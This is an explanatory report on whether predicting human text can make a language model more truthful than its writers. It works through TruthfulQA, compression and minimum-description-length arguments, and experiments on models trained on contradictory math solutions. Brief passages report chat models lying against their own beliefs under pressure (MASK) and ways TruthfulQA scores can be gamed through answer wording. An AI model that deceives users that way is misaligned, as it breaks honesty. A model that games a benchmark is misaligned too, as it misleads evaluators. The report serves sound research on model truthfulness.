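# Can predicting human text make a language model more truthful than the people who wrote it?

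## What the argument claims and what it has to show

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building one, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, or *parameters*, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually follow. This task is called *next-token prediction*, and a model that has only had pretraining is a *base model*. The chat assistants most people use have had further training on instructions and human ratings. Zhicheng Lin points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that this later training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge. A chat assistant's behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what prediction alone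 produced.

Pretraining lowers a model's *loss*, its average surprise per token in bits. The surprise at a token is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of a half gives one bit and a quarter gives two. If a body of text completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" three times in four and "Sydney" otherwise, a model that gives 0.75 to Canberra and 0.25 to Sydney has an average loss of 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits on that token. A model that gives 0.99 to Canberra and 0.01 to Sydney is closer to the truth but has a higher loss, 1.67 bits. When nothing in the context hints at who is writing, a model minimizes its loss by reproducing the writers' error rate.

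In this report, *truthfulness* means whether what a model states is true, and *honesty* means whether what it states matches what it represents as true. A model can be honest but wrong if its picture of the world is false, and a well-informed model can still be dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It elicits a model's underlying belief, then presses the model to lie and checks whether it contradicts that belief (as summarised in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, 2025). Larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

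### The ceiling claim and TruthfulQA

The ceiling claim holds that a model that learns from human text can be no more truthful than humans, because pretraining rewards imitating people, mistakes included. *Transcendence* (2024) argues against one form of this claim, that a model that mimics people can at best match an expert. A looser version is the slogan that language models are "the average of the internet". Zhicheng Lin rightly calls this a misconception, because a model learns a distribution that depends on the context, and different prompts bring out different parts of it. But some of his examples of AI systems going beyond human practice, such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, pair a language model with a program that checks its output. The checker accounts for much of their success, so they don't refute the ceiling claim about prediction by itself.

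The claim's best-known support is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, on subjects from health and law to conspiracies. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the questions to elicit *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that have high probability under the training text. They distinguished these from errors a model makes because it has failed to learn something. For example, when asked for 1241 × 123, the language model GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643, an error that doesn't reflect a popular misconception. They reasoned that a larger model that predicts better should make fewer errors of this kind but more imitative ones.

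To build TruthfulQA, researchers tested questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Its answers were both true and informative on 21% of questions, compared with 87% for the human.

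Larger models were less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. The smallest GPT-3 model's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror was that you smash a mirror. A mid-sized model's answer was that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces, and the largest model's was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

The small models scored well partly because they gave less informative answers than the larger ones. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where models could not avoid answering. The questions had been picked to defeat GPT-3, so they might have exploited some quirk of wording. However, when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia of the same form, larger models did better. GPT-Neo/J, which played no part in the selection, showed the same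 decline with size as GPT-3. Lin and colleagues conceded that some questions probably exposed weaknesses other than imitation. Still, the evidence that many of the errors were imitative is fairly good.

### What later work did to the result

The decline with size has not lasted. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, an update from early 2025, reports that scores now seem to rise with size even among base models, though this may not hold when models write their own answers. The strongest chat model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. Base models still did substantially worse than chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from training after pretraining.

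Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, collected scores for 63 base models and found that truthfulness falls as general ability rises among small models, but past a certain size the two rise together. That size is about 0.12 billion parameters in one family and 7 billion in another, and some families whose developers curated the training data show no fall at all. This is a single-author preprint with loose estimates (for the best-studied family, the interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion). The finding is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 result unless something besides size matters, since the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and should have been well past any such threshold.

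Other recent measurements mostly agree that larger models now do better. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rose with size in every model family tested and that models under a billion parameters scored below chance on TruthfulQA. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how many corrective training examples a base model needs to reach a truthfulness target. In its pilot, the number fell roughly in proportion to the increase in model size, but larger models had much less of an advantage when the target was set relative to each model's starting error.

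It is unclear how much any of these scores mean. Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision procedure could in theory get 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The makers responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. They also found that models did about equally well on both versions, which suggests that the models had not been using this procedure. But the wording of the answers in the new version still gives clues about which one is true. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the answer pairs alone, and it picked the true answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

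In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) reached 68.9% using only six surface features, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. According to the paper's project page, a quarter of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that some of this difference is to be expected, because "no" is often the right reply to a question about a myth. When they removed the worst pairs, 476 of 790 remained, and 14 open models kept much the same ranking, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores themselves. The 2021 finding is also more secure than these critiques might suggest, because its main test had models write their own answers, with no options to compare.

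The ceiling claim is based on a real phenomenon, since models do repeat common errors. But given the history, its most alarming implication, that models must repeat more of these errors as they get better at prediction, now looks wrong.

### Sutskever's reply

In the March 2023 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever disagreed. He granted that, on the surface, a model that learns to predict people can only copy them. But he argued that one could ask a capable enough model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, and the model could extrapolate to such a person even if none exists.

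Patel asked where the insight would come from. Sutskever answered, "From the data of regular people." He said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token", because a model cannot compress the statistics of text without understanding what produces them. He expected the extrapolation to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

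The phrase "underlying reality" covers two things here. It sounds like the world that people write about. Yet when Sutskever spelled it out he turned to the writers, to their thoughts, feelings and ideas, all of which he thought a model could deduce from their text. A sceptic can grant him the writers without any trouble, since a good model of a mistaken person includes the mistake. The imagined wise person raises a further difficulty. The model has to extrapolate in the right direction, and Sutskever gave no reason why it should arrive at what is true and not at what regular people think a wise person sounds like. (He was speaking off the cuff, and about human performance in general. Truthfulness is a special case.)

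### From facts to text

Both sides can accept the same rough account of where text comes from:

facts → evidence → beliefs → text

One TruthfulQA question is about knuckle-cracking, and GPT-3's answer was that it may lead to arthritis. Whether it does is a fact about joints. The evidence includes medical studies and the hands of everyone who has the habit. Most people look at none of this and take their belief from a parent, and some of them later write it down. Something can go wrong at each step from the fact to the written text, because evidence can mislead, people can ignore it, and writers joke, lie and make up stories.

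A base model gets only the text, so the sceptic says it can infer the writers' beliefs but not the facts behind them. Information theory supports a version of this claim. If facts influence text only through beliefs, then the text cannot carry more information about the facts than the beliefs do. This is the data-processing inequality, *I*(facts; text) ≤ *I*(facts; beliefs).

But "beliefs" in that formula means the beliefs of all the writers combined, including the trivial ones. If a thousand people each mentioned in passing that a grandmother cracked her knuckles for sixty years, and how her hands turned out, their remarks together would be evidence about whether the habit causes arthritis. Every one of them might still believe that it does, because none of them has compared the remarks. The inequality limits what anyone could infer from the whole body of text, so a model could still reach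 conclusions that the writers themselves did not. This is probably the most charitable way to read Sutskever's remark about regular people.

### Four steps that can fail separately

For a model to go from those scattered remarks to correcting something people had wrong, each of the following must be true. Any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

1. The text carries information about the facts. It carries none if every writer copied the belief from a single source, since the text would then read the same whichever way the fact lay.
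2. Low loss requires using that information. For the capital of Australia it doesn't. A model that has only the frequencies of "Canberra" and "Sydney" already has the lowest loss available on that token, and a sceptic will say that a model of the writers' beliefs does equally well everywhere else.
3. Trained models do use it. A real model has limited size and limited training, and may never learn something that would lower its loss. GPT-3's multiplication is a likely example: a model that could multiply would predict worked sums better, and GPT-3 had not learned to.
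4. People can get what the model represents out as statements. A base model might represent the truth about knuckles and still produce the myth, because the myth is what usually follows the question. Chat models are not exempt, given how readily Ren and colleagues found them lying under pressure.

TruthfulQA records only a model's answers. A false answer might reflect a failure at any of the four steps, and Lin and colleagues noted that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer it fails to give. A true answer is nearly as ambiguous. TruthfulQA's 2025 update attributes scores to a mixture of background knowledge and "truthful orientation", and the latter comes partly from later training. Evidence about the argument's middle steps has to come from experiments that control the training text or from looking inside the model.

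### More truthful than whom?

"More truthful than the people who wrote it" is also ambiguous, and some readings are much easier to satisfy than others.

The easiest is to beat the average writer. In the example above, writers named the right capital three times in four. A model that has learned exactly those frequencies and always gives its most probable answer outputs "Canberra", the writers' majority answer, every time. The same procedure makes the model less accurate than the average writer wherever most writers are wrong.

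Beating the best writer is a harder standard. It is the one used in *Transcendence*, where the main case is a model that learns chess from the games of players below a set skill level. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the standard to factual knowledge. They invented a world of fictional facts, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained a small model on the experts' writing. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts and made their errors independently, the model's most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time. When the model sampled answers in proportion to their probability, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

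Real errors are rarely independent, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge, because non-experts tend to share misconceptions. A model can still be more truthful across subjects than any one writer if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers would then supply most of the text on law, and other experts would supply most of the text on subjects that lawyers know less well.

On the hardest reading to satisfy, the model must beat all the writers together by stating a truth that none of them had and that neither a vote nor a referral to the right expert would have supplied. In the strong case, the model is right about something every writer has wrong. Abreu and colleagues come closest, with questions that need one fact from one expert and a second fact from another, but a committee of those experts could have worked out the answer.

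Voting and referral are enough to refute the ceiling claim on the two easier readings, without appealing to any reality beneath the text. Sutskever's argument is needed only for the hardest reading, which TruthfulQA doesn't test. People already know the answers to all its questions, and each answer has a published source. The participant who scored 94% had internet access and a suggested two minutes per question, so a model with a perfect score would have matched a careful person with a search engine.

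## Why a true description of the world can be shorter than a list of errors

Sutskever uses compression to explain how a model could learn things from ordinary people's text that none of them knew. Predicting text is provably equivalent to compressing it. Whether the best compression must include the facts depends on the text, as a small invented example can show.

### Prediction as compression

Lossless compression turns a text into a shorter string of bits from which someone else can recover every character. A language model can do this using *arithmetic coding*, a technique from the 1970s. The sender and receiver each have a copy of the model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. If the model gives 0.75 to "Canberra" and 0.25 to "Sydney", Canberra gets the interval from 0 to 0.75 and Sydney gets the rest.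 The sender keeps the actual token's interval, divides it in the same way for the next token, and repeats this to the end of the text. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities of all the actual tokens. The sender transmits a binary fraction inside that interval. The receiver runs the same model and recovers each token by checking which interval the fraction falls in.

Picking out a stretch of width *w* takes about log₂(1/*w*) bits. The widths multiply, so the bits add, and each token takes exactly its surprise, −log₂ *p* bits. A model's total loss on a text is therefore within a bit or two of the length of the compressed text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces this equivalence back to Claude Shannon's papers of 1948 and 1951. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves the converse, that for schemes such as arithmetic coding,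 one can turn a near-optimal compressor into an accurate next-token predictor.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) tested this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common compression program gzip. It also compressed images and recorded speech better than PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound, although it was trained mostly on text. However, the receiver needs the model too. With Chinchilla's parameters included, at two bytes each, the total was 140 times the size of the original Wikipedia text.

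### Counting the theory as well as the data

The *minimum description length* principle, or MDL, counts both. In its simplest version, the best theory *H* for some data *D* is the one that minimizes

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*)

where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state the theory and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the number needed to state the data once the receiver has the theory. If the theory assigns probabilities, the second term is −log₂ *P*(*D* | *H*), which is the loss again. This is a *two-part code*.

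In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the example of a table of heights and the times objects took to fall from them. Instead of writing out every time in full, you can use fewer bits by stating Newton's law as a polynomial with a few coefficients and then listing the small amounts by which each measurement departs from it. A polynomial with enough coefficients would pass through every point exactly, but its coefficients would take more bits to state than they saved.

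Jorma Rissanen developed MDL from 1978 onwards. Ray Solomonoff had published a related theory of prediction in 1964, which Rissanen didn't know at the time. Solomonoff's predictor considers every computer program that could be generating a sequence. A program of length ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. Programs that predict badly lose weight as the data comes in, and the predictor's forecast is the weighted average of all of them. Since the average includes every program, the probability it gives to a sequence *x* is at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that any particular program *q* gives it. Taking logarithms,

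total loss of Solomonoff's predictor on *x* ≤ total loss of *q* on *x* + ℓ(*q*)

The predictor never falls behind *q* by more than the length of *q*, however long the sequence. A short program that predicts text well would therefore soon dominate the forecast. But no computer can run this predictor. Chedid (2026) explains in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* that running it would require knowing which programs will eventually produce the observed sequence and which will run forever without doing so, which no general procedure can determine.

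Grünwald describes the minimum description length (MDL) principle's preference for simplicity as a strategy for learning from limited data, and rejects the idea that simple theories are more likely to be true. Rissanen went further and objected to methods that assume there is a "true state of nature" behind the data. As a sanity check, Grünwald does want MDL to find the theory that generated the data, if that theory is among the candidates and there is enough data. But people generate text, mistakes included, so we need a further argument to show that a theory of how they write would include the facts.

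### A thousand questions

Suppose 20 writers each answer the same 1,000 questions, and each question has 16 possible answers. Each writer is right 90% of the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to give any of the 15 wrong answers.

Coding each statement separately takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, or 80,000 bits for all 20,000 statements. The alternative is to send a table of the true answers first, for 4,000 bits. A correct statement then has probability 0.9 and costs 0.15 bits. Any particular wrong statement has probability 0.1/15, or 1 in 150, and costs 7.23 bits. The average is

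0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 7.23 ≈ 0.86 bits

which comes to about 17,200 bits for all the statements, and 21,200 with the table.

So far, compression seems to favour the truth only because the writers' correct answers agree with one another and their errors don't. One entry in the table therefore covers many correct statements, while each error needs its own correction. An entry is useful because its answer is common, whether or not it is true, so taking a vote on each question would have produced the same table.

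In a modified version of this example, 90% of writers give the same wrong answer to 50 of the questions, and the other 10% are spread evenly over the remaining 15 answers, one of which is the truth. A table of the most common answers still takes 4,000 bits and still predicts statements at 0.86 bits each. A table of true answers now predicts badly on the 50 questions, which adds about 6,300 bits. The sender can avoid this by adding a list of the misconceptions. Identifying which 50 of the 1,000 questions they affect takes log₂ C(1000, 50) ≈ 282 bits, where C(1000, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 things from 1,000. (*Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* counts the bits for choosing some items from a larger set in the same way.) Identifying which of the 15 wrong answers is the popular one takes 50 × log₂ 15 ≈ 195 bits. The table of truths therefore needs about 477 bits more than the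 table of popular answers and predicts the text no better, so compression favours the popular answers.

Finally, suppose that a 500-bit theory generates all 1,000 true answers. 500 bits is about 60 characters of plain text, enough for a formula or two. Together, the theory and the list of misconceptions take about 977 bits and predict the statements exactly as well as the 4,000-bit table of popular answers.

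| Code | Bits for the answers | Bits for the statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each statement separately | none | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Table of popular answers | 4,000 | 17,200 | 21,200 |
| Table of true answers and list of misconceptions | 4,477 | 17,200 | 21,700 |
| Theory and list of misconceptions | 977 | 17,200 | 18,200 |

The theory also implies the true answers to the 50 questions that most writers got wrong. Each writer had a 1 in 150 chance of answering any one of these correctly, so on about 44 of them none of the 20 writers gave the true answer. Neither a vote nor referral to the best writer could have recovered those answers. Recovering them is the strong case of beating all the writers together, and the most the compression argument can offer.

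A model that used this code would still predict the misconception when asked one of the 50 questions, because the list of misconceptions overrides the theory for those questions. The model would contain what it needs to work out the true answer, but it would not state that answer.

### What the theory needs

The truth has to follow from something much shorter than a list of true answers. In the example, any theory shorter than about 3,500 bits would beat the table of popular answers.

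Other text also has to support the theory. On the 50 questions themselves the theory saves nothing, since the code has to override it. Its savings come from the 950 questions that writers mostly get right. Averaged over all the questions, it saves about 3.5 bits per question, so a 500-bit theory becomes worth including once there are about 140 questions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put this trade-off in a general form. Leaving out what no model could predict, the expected cost of using a model *p* on *N* examples is

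*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*)

where *L*(*p*) is the length of the model and *D*(*p*) is the average number of bits it wastes per example compared with a perfect predictor. The first term is fixed and the second grows with the amount of data, so more data favours longer and more accurate models.

The answers to the 950 questions must also depend on the part of the theory that gives the truth about the other 50. Suppose that 400 of the theory's 500 bits generate the answers to the 950, and the remaining 100 bits are relevant only to the 50. The shortest code then leaves out those 100 bits, and with them the truth about the 50 questions. It uses 400 bits for the theory, 282 to mark the 50 questions and 200 to state their popular answers, for a total of 882 bits instead of 977. Compression therefore favors representing the truth about a misconception only if the same part of the theory helps to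 predict something else.

On the other hand, writers don't have to be right about most things. With the 500-bit theory, the number of shared misconceptions could rise from 50 to about 660 of the 1,000 questions before the table of popular answers became the shorter code. This assumes that the misconceptions are unrelated, which is generous.

The number of writers also matters. With one writer per question instead of 20, adding a table of answers lengthens the code from 4,000 bits for the statements alone to about 4,860. The theory still shortens the code, but the list of misconceptions no longer does, because it takes up 477 bits and saves only about 316. The shortest code is the theory without the list, at about 1,680 bits. It gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 on all 1,000 questions, including the 50.

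So a good compressor might correct errors that few people have written down but repeat the common ones. TruthfulQA concentrates on common errors, which are the ones a compressor gains most by memorizing.

### Where the advantage disappears

Many facts don't follow from any short theory. Little in geography or history would let someone work out that Australia's capital is Canberra if every text named Sydney. For an isolated fact like this, storing the truth alongside the popular answer takes another 3.9 bits in the example and doesn't improve prediction. The compression argument therefore applies much better to arithmetic or mechanics than to dates, names and places, which make up much of the knowledge people want from a truthful model.

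A false theory can also be as short as the true one. Suppose half the writers answer from the true theory and half from a false theory of the same length. The shortest code includes both theories and uses up to one bit per statement to record which one the writer used. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would not change the code's length. If all the writers used the false theory, the code would contain only that theory. Astrology is a fairly good real example, since a small set of rules about signs and planets generates many statements that astrologers agree on.

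A defender of the argument could reply that a true theory also helps to predict text on other subjects. The same arithmetic helps to predict bank statements, recipes and engineering reports, and a false arithmetic would need exceptions in all of them. This seems right for arithmetic, but it is much less convincing for a false doctrine that has little bearing on anything else people write about, because no other text counts against it.

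Errors cause a different problem when they follow a pattern. Suppose a 60-bit rule generates all 50 misconceptions, as it might if people tended to name a country's largest city when asked for its capital. The rule replaces the 477-bit list and, unlike the list, is worth learning even with one writer per question. The shortest code then includes the rule, so it no longer predicts the truth on all 1,000 questions. The rule also predicts the mistake on new questions that nobody has answered yet. Many human errors do follow patterns of this kind, which strengthens the sceptic's case.

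The length of a theory also depends on the language used to state it. A theory that takes 500 bits in one programming language might take 5,000 in another, and the table of popular answers would then be shorter. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data, so with enough data the choice of language stops mattering. But Grünwald points out that with small samples the result can depend on arbitrary details of the language. In a neural network, the network's design has the same effect as the choice of language. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes the design as an implicit prior, which gives shorter codes to some hypotheses than to others, so a law that physicists can write on one line may or may not have a short code in a network.

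### Networks do not search for the shortest code

A network with billions of parameters may be a shorter description than its parameter count suggests. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a *prequential* code, which doesn't require sending the parameters. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure. The sender encodes the first batch of data with the untrained network, both train their networks on that batch, the sender encodes the next batch with the improved network, and so on. By the end, the receiver has the data and can rebuild the trained network from it.

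The length of this code is the sum of the losses at each stage. Yang and colleagues subtract the trained network's loss on the same data from this length and use the difference as a measure of the network's complexity. A language model that reads each text once during pretraining is in effect producing such a code, and the code's total length may be far less than one would guess from Chinchilla's file size. In the invented example, a network that learned the theory early would have a shorter code than one that slowly filled in a table.

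But ordinary training uses *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters a little in whichever direction lowers the loss. It doesn't search for the network with the shortest code. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) explains that developers get some preference for simplicity by penalizing a rough measure of complexity, such as the size of the parameters, or by relying on whatever preference the network and training procedure already have.

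Even when researchers add description length to the training objective, gradient descent can fail to find the short solution. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. They also set one network's parameters by hand to compute the answer correctly. This network took about 870 bits to describe and was right on every test string, including those longer than any in the training data. Training from random parameters, with description length in the objective, produced a network that took about 2.8 million bits to describe. It fitted the training data perfectly but was right about 60% of the time on the longer strings, where guessing would give about 50%. The hand-set network scored clearly better on the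 objective, so the failure was in the search.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, further trained small networks that already predicted strings from simple artificial languages perfectly, so training did not have to find the solution. With gradient descent, the networks drifted away from the perfect solution and got worse on test strings, with or without one of the usual penalties on large parameters. Gradient descent cannot optimize a minimum description length (MDL) objective, so for that they used a search that mutates networks and keeps the best. The MDL objective mostly kept the perfect solution or found a shorter one that was nearly as good. When they ran the same search on a fragment of English, the network selected for loss alone ended up 39% above the lowest possible loss on test strings, compared with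 2% for the one selected by MDL.

These are tiny problems with exact solutions, and a language model could do well with a rough version of a theory. There is also some evidence that networks behave as if they were trading length against accuracy. Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, but its colour was an easier and less reliable clue, and a watermark identified the image's source. Calculations of code length predict that a learner with little data will use the colour and one with more data will use the shape. With still more data, it will also memorize the watermarks if they are informative enough. Marty and colleagues report that the networks changed clues as predicted. In text, the equivalent of the watermark would be a sign of who is writing, so a model with enough data should learn its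 sources' habits as well as what they have in common.

The preference for short solutions may also weaken as networks grow. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares two ways a transformer can handle a set of training tasks, learning a general method or memorizing the tasks. Early in training, the general method has the advantage because it is simpler. If the tasks aren't varied enough, memorizing takes over later because it fits the training data better. Wider networks behaved as if they had a weaker preference for simplicity, and so moved towards memorizing. If the same holds for language models, a large one might store the table of popular answers, while a smaller one would have to replace it with a theory.

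Yang and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether reasoning from simplicity applies to very large networks. The direct test is to train models on text that contains both true and false answers and see which answers they assign higher probability. Krestnikov (2026) did this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, and he now regards compression as the motivation for his experiments rather than a mechanism he measured.

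## Experiments on models trained on contradictory text

Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each presented once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The problems covered arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, and the models had between 3.5 and 86 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Right and wrong solutions were equally common and had the same layout, so a model could favor the right ones only because of their content. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its latest version withdraws several claims from the first.

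In one version of the training text, the errors were random. For example, a slip at one step might change the answer to 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* from 2*x* + 15 to 2*x* + 11. In another version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, as if written by a pupil who thought, for example, that *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*.

### Counting every possible wrong answer

The obvious test is whether the model assigns a higher probability to a right solution than to a wrong one. Its *pair accuracy* is the percentage of problems on which it does.

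This test misleads when errors can take many forms. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and all the model has learned about errors is that half of all solutions contain one. It assigns a probability of 50% to the right answer and splits the other 50% evenly among the wrong ones, so each gets 5%. The right answer is then ten times as likely as any single wrong answer, although the model doesn't favor right answers over wrong ones overall.

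Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that his error generator could have produced:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + total *P* of all possible wrong answers)

In the example, this is 50 / (50 + 10 × 5), or 50%. A model that had memorized each problem's error would also score 50%, because it would put the other 50% on that one error. Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50% however many errors are possible. With random errors, a problem had 12 possible wrong solutions on average.

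### Random errors and a single false rule

| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share | False rule: share | False rule: share, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the errors were random, the largest model gave the correct solution a share of 59.0%. This rises to 77.6% if the only wrong solution counted is the one that appeared in the training text, and pair accuracy was 87.4%. The advantage over chance is therefore 9 points, though it appears to be 28 or 37 on the pairwise measures. A model of the same size trained on a separate collection, in which each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution, gave the correct solution a share of 59.4%.

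The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they preferred errors, because a model that is bad at arithmetic gives some probability to wrong answers even if it has never seen one. When Krestnikov trained models on related problems without errors, the largest gave the correct answer a probability of 99.7%, and the smallest gave it only 64.1%. This effect could hide a small preference for the truth.

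Models of every size showed no preference between correct solutions and those produced by the false rule. One rule produces only one wrong solution per problem, so the probability given to wrong solutions is not split among several. The correct solutions' shares fell below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Where the lengths matched, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

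The 59% is higher than the training task rewards. As with the capital of Australia, a model gets the lowest loss by reproducing the error rate, which here is half, so a model that gives correct solutions 59% underestimates how often errors occur. The most likely explanation is that networks learn correct solutions more easily than random errors. If so, the result comes from how networks learn rather than from what accurate prediction requires.

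The 59% score might also not reflect a preference. A model that assigned exactly 50% probability to correct solutions could still score 59% if about 30% of the remaining probability went to mistakes the generator never makes, because the score excludes those mistakes. Krestnikov concedes that his error-free training runs don't rule out some kind of bias in models trained on contradictions.

He also had the models write solutions to 500 test problems, taking the most probable token at each step. The largest model solved 52.8% after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the false rule. There was a gap at every model size. Splitting may explain much of this gap, since always choosing the most probable answer favours the right one when errors are scattered, as in the simulation by Abreu and colleagues. Splitting makes pair accuracy a less reliable measure of preference, but here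 it helps anyone who only wants correct answers.

### What the withdrawn experiments measured

The first version of the preprint claimed that a model's preference for the truth grows with the description length of the falsehood, as reasoning from the two-part code might suggest. Two of Krestnikov's experiments seemed to show this.

In one experiment, he varied the number of false rules and picked a rule at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, which looked like a penalty for having to record which rule applied. But on the same models the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the whole jump came from splitting.

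In the other experiment, a single false rule for multiplication added an amount from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. Longer tables take more bits to describe. In the largest model, the correct answer's share rose with table length, from 55.6% to 71.8%, when it was compared only with the wrong answer in the training text. When it was compared with every wrong answer the table could have produced, its share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for the four table lengths. The models hadn't fully learned the longer tables, so they spread their probability over the entries. This left less probability on the one wrong answer in the text, which raised the correct answer's share in the first comparison.

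Krestnikov now withdraws the claim about description length. He also withdraws the claims that models of every size prefer the truth and that consistent errors push the correct answer below chance.

This is less damaging to the compression argument than it might seem. Even a 64-entry table would take only a few hundred bits, and it would save several bits on every wrong solution, so the shortest code for a thousand or more problems would include it. That code would predict the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, regardless of which took longer to describe. An ideal compressor would therefore have produced a flat line too, so the experiment could hardly have detected whether a model was compressing well.

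Consistency alone doesn't guarantee that a false rule will do as well as the correct one. The only consistent false rule that did worse came from the table with one entry. It added the same amount to the first multiplication in every problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct answer got 55.6% in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest. The correct and false solutions were nearly equal in length, and every training run was above 50%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. One guess is that the other steps in the same solution still followed true arithmetic, so the model had to learn where the false rule applied as well as what it was.

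### Errors that the model can predict

In a later experiment, Krestnikov kept the possible wrong answers fixed, at about 17 or 18 per problem, and changed only how wrong answers were selected for the training text. In the *learnable* version, the error came from a ten-entry table, and the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determined which entry was used. A model could therefore predict the mistake, which it could not do in the random version. These models were larger and used a more recent design, Qwen3, and Krestnikov tested them on problems that they had not trained on.

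At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9% when the errors were random and 43.4% when they were learnable. With a single false rule, it was 49.9%. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%. The pattern held up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the three main conditions gave 56.6%, 43.7% and 49.3%. However, the models above 474 million parameters had only two training runs per condition. The share therefore seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error rather than on how many bits the error takes to describe.

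But a share of 43.4% doesn't show that the model had come to favour the falsehood, because the correct answer still had about 65% when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit picked out. These averages imply that the model gave roughly 43% of the probability to the correct answer, 24% to the predictable error and 32% to all other errors. The model could have moved towards the false system, or it could have been less certain about the arithmetic. Krestnikov can't tell which, because he saved only ratios of probabilities and deleted the trained models. The random and learnable versions also used different problems, so one set may have been easier to learn from.

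The design of the network may matter too. With the older GPT-2 design, a model of 413 million parameters scored only 51.2% against random errors, and one of its two runs was practically at 50%. On held-out problems the 86-million-parameter model scored 45.5%, so its 59.0% applies only to problems it had already seen. (Some of this difference is again poor arithmetic, since a model of that size trained without errors scored 91%.)

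### Frequency and ordinary prose

When consistent errors are more common than correct solutions, models prefer the errors. When 60% of the text followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and this rose to 90% of pairs when 80% of the text followed the rule. Each problem had only one false solution, so these figures are not affected by probability being split among different errors.

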